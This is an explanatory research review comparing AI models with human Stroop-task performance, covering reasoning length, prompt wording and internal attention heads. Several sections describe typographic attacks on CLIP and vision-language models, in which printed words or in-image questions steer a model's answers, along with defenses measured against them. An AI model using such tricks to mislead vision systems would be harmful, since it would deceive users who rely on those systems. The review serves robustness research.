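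### Do reasoning models spend longer on conflicting words?

The closest equivalent to people's slower responses is probably the length of the reasoning some models write before they answer. Researchers measure this length in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of models' reasoning length on congruent and incongruent Stroop trials. On other tasks, reasoning length often increases with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic, where the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. It also cites a finding that reasoning models write more when information goes against a common association, as in tests of implicit bias. Of these results, this is the most similar to the Stroop task, where a habitual association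 also works against the correct answer.

Part of such a correlation may only reflect the length of the question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which deals with inferring the best explanation, reports that human response times correlated with item length at 0.669. The study therefore controlled for item length, and for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the link between the length of the model's reasoning and human response time remained strong. This problem would hardly arise in a Stroop experiment, because the word RED is the same length whether it appears in red or in blue.

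The link is less consistent on tasks that people do quickly. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared several reasoning models with people on 50 items made from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the items that took people longer. In one experiment, it also wrote more about items on which people's answers were more evenly divided, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 under two prompts. No other model did this reliably under both prompts. Naming an ink colour takes people about half a second, so it may be more like these quick judgements than like solving a syllogism.

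Longer reasoning also doesn't guarantee a better answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, and found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on complex problems. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested language models on psychological tasks and concluded that reasoning often doesn't fully make up for their weak control of attention. A model that wrote more on incongruent Stroop trials might therefore be resolving the conflict, or it might be alternating between the two colours.

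A model's reasoning might also be longer for RED in blue than for RED in red just because there is more to describe, even if both trials are equally easy for it. A model that begins by writing down what it sees has to name two colours for RED in blue but only one for RED in red. Comparing RED in blue with TABLE in blue would reduce this problem, because both descriptions include a word and a separate ink colour.

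A better test would limit the length of the reasoning instead of measuring it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* limited reasoning in open models and found that the best limit depended on the model and the task. On one set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter one with 2,000. A Stroop version could stop a model at different points in its reasoning about the same image and ask for the ink colour. If the model resolved conflict as people do, it would tend to give the word when stopped early and the ink colour when allowed to continue.

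## Does telling a model which cue to report remove the error?

A clear instruction removes many of a generative model's errors but seldom all of them, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how many remain. CLIP takes no instructions, and rewording its candidate texts helps little unless the new texts mention the misleading word.

People in a Stroop experiment know they should name the ink color, but CLIP usually gets only the text "a photo of a [label]" for each possible answer. Lemesle and colleagues point out that this wording is ambiguous, because it could refer to the written word or to the rest of the picture. If so, "iPod" may be an acceptable answer for an apple with "iPod" written on it, and it would be unfair to compare CLIP's errors with those of people who know what to report.

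### Does CLIP "know" that it sees an apple?

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, raised this objection in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, soon after the attack first appeared. He warned against claims like "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod", because CLIP has to complete a caption with a single class name. It might represent both the apple and the paper and still have no way to report both.

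The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had already been solved. Branwen said these were "attacks" only in a very generous sense, because CLIP can distinguish the object from the text, and he considered its ability to read a strength. Short class names can be ambiguous even without an attack. For example, "crane" in ImageNet could mean a bird or a machine. Branwen linked to demonstrations in which more carefully worded candidate texts greatly reduced the errors, and Shah then concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

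"Solved" was too strong, because later experiments with candidate texts had mixed results. But Shah's original point has held up. Switching off CLIP's text heads often lets it identify the right object, so the embedding must usually contain information about that object.

*Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022) extended the argument by describing typographic attacks as one kind of "ambiguity attack". People can ask many questions about a photograph, such as what object it shows, what someone in it is doing, or what the writing in it says. An attacker who adds text adds a question that CLIP can answer correctly, and nothing indicates to CLIP that the user meant a different one.

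They tested this on photographs that came with correct answers to two such questions, and gave CLIP those two answers as the only candidates. CLIP chose the object over the written word 50.3% of the time, so it had no overall preference for text. On individual photographs, though, its preference was usually strong and hard to predict. It sometimes chose small lettering over a large object, or a minor object over an obvious action. These photographs presumably contained mostly incidental writing, whereas an attacker makes the word easy to see.

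### Rewording the candidate texts

If ambiguity causes the errors, texts that clearly refer to the picture should prevent most of them. Lemesle and colleagues tried seven alternatives to "a photo of a [label]" on their photographs with words across the middle. The table shows how often the word changed CLIP's answer when the words and labels named basic categories, such as "dog". X stands for the label and Y for the word on the photograph.

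| Candidate text | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| "a photo of a X" | 74.0% |
| Three texts about the picture, such as "a red word label over a picture of a X" | 62.7–69.7% |
| Three texts about the word, such as "a text that says X" | 78.0–88.2% |
| "the word Y written in a red font over a picture of a X" | 34.9% |

Candidate texts that mentioned the picture lowered the error rate by only 4 to 11 percentage points. Texts that named the written word more than halved it, probably because the word then appears in every candidate. If all the candidates mention "electric", the lettering fits them about equally well, so CLIP's choice can depend on the picture. This cancels the word's influence without telling CLIP to ignore it, but it works only if the user already knows the word.

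With text that named the written word, more than 30% of CLIP's answers still changed in every condition. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with reading, since nonsense strings alone changed between 18% and 28% of answers. The condition with basic words and broad labels such as "animal" supports this. The written word was never one of the labels there, so there was less interference for that text to cancel, and the rate was 28.3% with the plain text and 31.0% with the text that named the word.

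Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tried a similar remedy on 500 ImageNet photographs with a wrong class name printed on each. They first gave CLIP two short options, "an image of" the object and "an image of" whatever the printed word named. They then added a longer version of each option that also described the printed word on top. This improved performance by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. One of the new options described the image exactly, so we would expect this result from Shah's argument. Again, the user had to know the misleading word to write the options.

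CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so the fuller options can't redirect its attention from the word to the object. Cheng and colleagues believe they do, because their heat maps changed with the text. But each map shows which parts of the image raise one option's score, so the maps differ between options even though the image embedding stays the same.

Menon and colleagues show more directly that changing the wording of a prompt doesn't change which question CLIP answers. They put a prefix such as "This is a photo of text that reads" before both candidate answers to specify the question, and checked whether CLIP chose the intended answer more often. They also trained a few extra tokens for each question and fed them into the image encoder with the picture.

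| Intended answer | Other candidate | Chosen without help | Change with a text prefix | Chosen with trained tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Written word | 50.3% | −9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written word | Object | 49.7% | +11% | 99.2% |
| Object | Action | 48.7% | −37.5% | 100% |
| Action | Object | 51.3% | +29.6% | 100% |
| Action | Written word | 43.7% | +7.3% | 100% |
| Written word | Action | 56.3% | +14.7% | 100% |

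In the first four rows, the prefix made CLIP choose the object less often. The drop was about as large when the question in the prefix was about the object as when it was about something else. CLIP evidently processed the prefix as additional text to match, not as a question.

The same trained tokens were used for every photograph and worked almost perfectly, which suggests that CLIP can favour a particular kind of information if something inside the image encoder specifies it. However, the test is easier than it looks because both candidates were correct, so tokens that pushed every embedding towards verbs would choose "stand" over "building" whatever the picture showed. This is less of a concern for written words, which can be of any kind. The tokens also had to be trained on labelled examples, whereas a person can be told what to report in one sentence.

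### Wording the question for a generative model

LLaVA gets its image information from a CLIP encoder but can also use a question. Cheng and colleagues showed that it could tell the object from the writing in an image on which CLIP, with the same encoder, failed. However, when they asked LLaVA 1.5 multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, counting and everyday knowledge, printing a wrong answer on each image still reduced its overall accuracy from 87.3% to 45.2%.

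Each colour question was clearly about the colour of a particular object, not a word printed elsewhere in the picture, yet accuracy still fell from 89.5% to 59.5%. Ambiguity in the questions can't easily explain this drop, although the model might have treated the printed colour word as a caption and relied on it.

Cheng and colleagues then changed the instructions. The last column shows how much the printed word lowered accuracy, averaged over the four question types.

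| Instruction | Loss of accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 42.3 |
| Focus on the visual aspects, then answer directly | 31.6 |
| Describe the image first | 24.1 |
| Describe it in visual detail first | 21.2 |
| Focus on the visual aspects and describe them in detail first | 19.7 |
| Do the same, then look for missed details before answering | 18.2 |

Telling the model to focus on what it could see reduced the loss by about 11 points, and also asking for a detailed description reduced it by another 12. Writing the description lets the model do more computation and gives it text to consult, but doesn't make the question clearer, so part of the benefit resembles what people gain from taking longer. LLaVA 1.5 is an early model, so its rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

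Teker and colleagues made their main question deliberately ambiguous, but they also gave one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, clearer instructions. On incongruent images, it named the ink 60.0% of the time when asked plainly for the ink colour. It named the ink only 31.1% of the time when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the written word.

Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. They then tested nine wordings, the first of which repeated the plain question. The table leaves out the answer-format instructions.

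| Wording | Ink colour named |
| --- | --- |
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image" | 83% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "state the ink color of the printed word" | 48% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
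| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% |
| "give only the ink color" | 31% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The figures probably cover all 100 images, including the ten congruent ones, because most of these percentages are impossible with 90 images. If the model got all ten congruent images right, its accuracy on the incongruent images ranges from about 16% to 97%.

The best result shows that the model had enough information to name nearly every ink colour and could do so despite the conflicting word. This rules out a word pathway too strong for any instruction to overcome. Simple ambiguity doesn't explain the table either, because "State the ink color of the letters" reached only 37%, though it is at least as clear as the question that reached 97%. Mentioning the word doesn't explain the difference, since the three lowest-scoring wordings don't mention it. Also, two later Qwen2.5-VL models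 made no errors in Hu's experiment, where the instructions told them not to read the words.

It seems more likely that some wordings engage the model's ability to name a colour more effectively than others. Perhaps the best wording was similar to questions in its training data. In Cohen and colleagues' network, each wording would give the colour pathway a different amount of help, even though a person would understand them all the same way. This result comes from only one 2024 model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

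Another test is to ask separately about the text and the object in the same image. On photographs with words over them, Wang and colleagues found average scores of 82.0% for the text and 72.1% for the object. These add up to 154.1%, so on average the models must have answered both questions correctly for at least 54% of the images. When the word conflicts with the object, the two correct answers differ, so in many cases the question must have determined which cue the models reported.

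Wang and colleagues interpret the 10-point difference as a preference for text. But models that scored well on the text also tended to score well on the object, with a correlation of 0.61. If models differed mainly in how strongly they preferred text, high scores on one would tend to go with low scores on the other, so general ability seems to matter more. On the Stroop images, the correlation between reading the word and naming the ink color was weaker, at 0.24.

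### When the question is in the picture

Models can fail on a question they usually understand if it appears in a different place. Zhao, Huang and colleagues released a benchmark in *What Color Is the Text?* (November 2025) and later added tests of newer models from April and May 2026. Each image shows a colour name in conflicting ink, such as "bronze" in the colour of denim. In one condition, the user's message asks "What color is the text?" In the other, this question appears in black letters inside the image, and the message asks the model to answer the question in the picture.

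Moving the question into the image multiplied the odds of an intrusion error by 9.9. At that ratio, a model that had given the written word on 10% of trials would give it on about 52%. All 16 models gave the word more often in this condition. The table shows some of the rates for the harder colour pairs.

| Model | Written word given, question in the message | Written word given, question in the image |
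| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qianfan-VL, 8 billion | 11.0% | 83.5% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that ambiguity can't explain the increase, because the question is the same in both conditions and the models mostly interpret it correctly when it is in the message. But moving the question into the image changes its meaning. "The text" could now refer to the question itself, which is black. The message also tells the model to take its instructions from writing in the image, but the model then has to disregard other writing there. A colour name near a question about colour may also look like the answer. The experiment shows that the models' choice of cue is fragile, but not that they identify the right cue and fail to suppress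 the other.

Putting the question in both the message and the image would help to separate these explanations. If errors then fell back to their usual level, the cause would be the question's absence from the message, where the models treat it as an instruction, and not the added lettering in the image.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether extra instructions could reduce errors in the harder arrangement. The table gives the percentage of answers that repeated the written word, this time for the easier colour pairs.

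| Added instruction | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | InternVL3.5, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.5 | 36.5 | 66.0 |
| Ignore the text and report the ink | 27.5 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Identify the ink, then the word, then report the ink | 13.5 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| Watch out for Stroop tricks | 4.0 | 15.5 | 9.5 |

Telling the models to ignore the text helped all three, though it did not help Qwen2-VL in Teker and colleagues' test. This is further evidence that mentioning the word doesn't always hurt performance. Explicit warnings also reduced intrusion errors substantially, but the models named the exact ink colour at most 9.5% of the time under any of these instructions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly replaces one kind of error with another.

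That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the scoring is very strict. The benchmark uses 59 colour names, including "glaucous" and "verdigris", and counts "blue" as wrong for denim. On plain patches with no text, Qwen3-VL gave the expected name for only 8.5% of the 59 colours, but for all 11 basic ones. Some of the new "errors" could be sensible descriptions of the ink colour. Scoring the answers by broad colour family would show whether the instructions made the models report the ink colour or only avoid the word.

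Recognising the conflict doesn't always prevent the error. In one example with partly covered letters, a Gemini 3 Flash model identified the image as a Stroop trick in its written reasoning but still followed the word. Because the model had evidently recognised the nature of the task, this fits the interference explanation better than a simple misunderstanding of the question, although one example can't show how common such errors are.

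### When the model has both answers

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied what happens inside models when two sources conflict and the question specifies one of them. For example, they paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. The caption was text input rather than writing in the picture, so this is not a typographic attack, but it is a cleaner test of instructions because the question names the source.

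All four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, still made more errors when the image and caption conflicted than when they were given only one. Most of the wrong answers came from the source the question hadn't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL usually followed the question but often reported the caption when asked about images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small pictures.

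Linear probes could recover both the image's label and the caption's label from the models' internal activity. Another probe could detect whether the image and caption agreed, with nearly perfect accuracy in the last layers. Hua and colleagues also strengthened individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL and looked for changes in its answers, to find out what determines which label the model reports.

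One head, called a router head, favoured whichever source the question specified. Other heads favoured the image or the caption regardless of the question. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with one head's output multiplied by ten.

| Question and pictures | Original | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the image, Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
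| About the caption, Pascal VOC | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| About the image, CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| About the caption, CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |

The router head is like the instruction units in Cohen and colleagues' network, because it strengthens different information depending on the task. Changing the image or caption heads is more like changing the strength of one pathway, which helps with one question and hurts with the other. Strengthening the router head improved the answers to both questions on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. So at least some of the original errors must have occurred because the instruction had too little influence, not because the model lacked the answer.

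The router head can't be the whole control mechanism. Even after the change, the model answered fewer than half of the image questions on CIFAR-10 correctly. On a set of bird pictures, strengthening the head lowered accuracy on caption questions from 78.1% to 73.2%. The same head may not control the choice between an object and a word inside one picture, where both cues first pass through the image encoder.

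Even when a model has understood a clear instruction, wrong task weights can still cause errors. These errors would look like interference, since a strong but irrelevant cue would determine the answer.

Reminders of the goal can help people too, so an improvement after a clearer instruction doesn't prove that the original error was unlike a human one. The difference is one of degree, because people make few errors to begin with and there is no sign that rephrasing "name the ink" would raise their accuracy from 24% to 97%.

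### When the label should decide

Telling a model to ignore all text would help it identify an apple labelled "iPod", but it would be a bad general rule, because people have to read the label to know what is in a closed tin. A false label on the tin would also mislead a careful person, so a model that repeats it has not necessarily chosen the wrong cue.

Adding a handwritten label with the correct class to every picture in CIFAR-10 raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% in an experiment by Stanislav Fort, which Shah summarised in the same newsletter. A model that always followed the label would be right as often as the labels were, so on these pictures it would be more accurate than CLIP without labels if more than about 87% of the labels were correct.

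The right cue can also depend on what someone needs to know. Teker and colleagues used an image generator to make realistic conflicts, such as a green sign that reads "STOP". CLIP favoured a description of the colour for this sign, but favoured the word for a red sign that read "EXIT". Neither choice is an error in itself, because a designer might ask about a sign's colour while a driver needs to know what it says. Unlike in the Stroop task, no single rule for choosing between word and colour fits every question about these signs.

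A good test of whether a model can choose the right cue without being told would be to show it a closed tin and a glass jar of olives, both labelled "peaches", and ask of each, "What is in this container?" The model should use the label for the tin and the visible contents for the jar. A model that always relies on text would answer "peaches" both times. A model that follows an instruction to ignore text would get the jar right but have no way to tell what is in the tin.

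If a model answered "peaches" for the jar, the experimenter could add "Go by what you can see through the glass". If the model gave that answer only because it treated labels as the best evidence of what containers hold, and it can follow the instruction, the added sentence should correct most such answers.
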